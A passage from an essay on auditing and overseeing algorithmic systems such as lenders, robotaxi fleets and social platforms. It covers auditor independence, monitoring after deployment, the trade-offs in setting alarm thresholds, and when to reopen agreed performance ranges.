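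Another weakness is that the company often chooses and pays its auditor. The Digital Services Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors tended to record emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

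Finally, the system may change after it passes a check. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished looking for alternatives to the old one, and Facebook changed its ranking weights several times in three years. An operator can rerun a fixed set of test cases on every new version, as long as some stay secret so that engineers can't tune the software to them. Results can also change even if the software doesn't, because the mix of loan applicants changes or drivers get used to robotaxis.

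Rahwan mentions a proposal by Amitai and Oren Etzioni for *oversight programs*, software that monitors other software while it is in use. Such a program could raise an alarm when results cross a threshold, but setting the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose a fleet that keeps to its agreement averages four dangerous passes a month. An alarm set at five would go off by chance in more than a third of months, and people would soon ignore it. An alarm set at nine would go off by chance about once every four years, but if the average rose to six, the alarm would take about six and a half months to go off.

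### Reopening the agreement

When an audit finds results outside the agreed range, the operator usually has to change the system rather than the agreement. For example, Waymo's cars have to stop for school buses however much people value shorter journeys. The trade-off needs a new decision when the agreed range no longer makes sense.

An agreed range can stop being suitable because better options appear. When the invented lender started using rent records, the gap in wrongful refusals fell to about 3 percentage points and profits rose, so a limit of 10 points would have become too lax. It can also happen because keeping to the range means giving up more than anyone expected, or because the operator starts using the system somewhere new. A fleet that moves from wide suburban roads to an old city centre may be unable to leave every cyclist 1.5 metres without stopping traffic. People's views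 may also change. An agreement could require a review on a fixed date, and an earlier one if any of these things happened or a fix failed.

Some parties have more power than others to demand a review. NHTSA can investigate a recall and require a better remedy, and the European Commission can open proceedings against a platform. The Austin school district had the best evidence about the buses, but its only options were to ask Waymo to stop and to consider suing. Other people may not know they have anything to complain about. Katyal quotes a civil liberties lawyer on job advertisements that employers had shown only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

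Katyal proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, because employees can often see what outsiders can't. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests that civil society groups run their own audits of implied values and present the results at public hearings, without needing policymakers' permission. That is realistic for a government programme with published rules and a randomized trial, but a group auditing a private fleet or lender would first need the company's records. A legal right to those records, and to a reply by a fixed date, would help organizations like the school district more than another invitation to comment.
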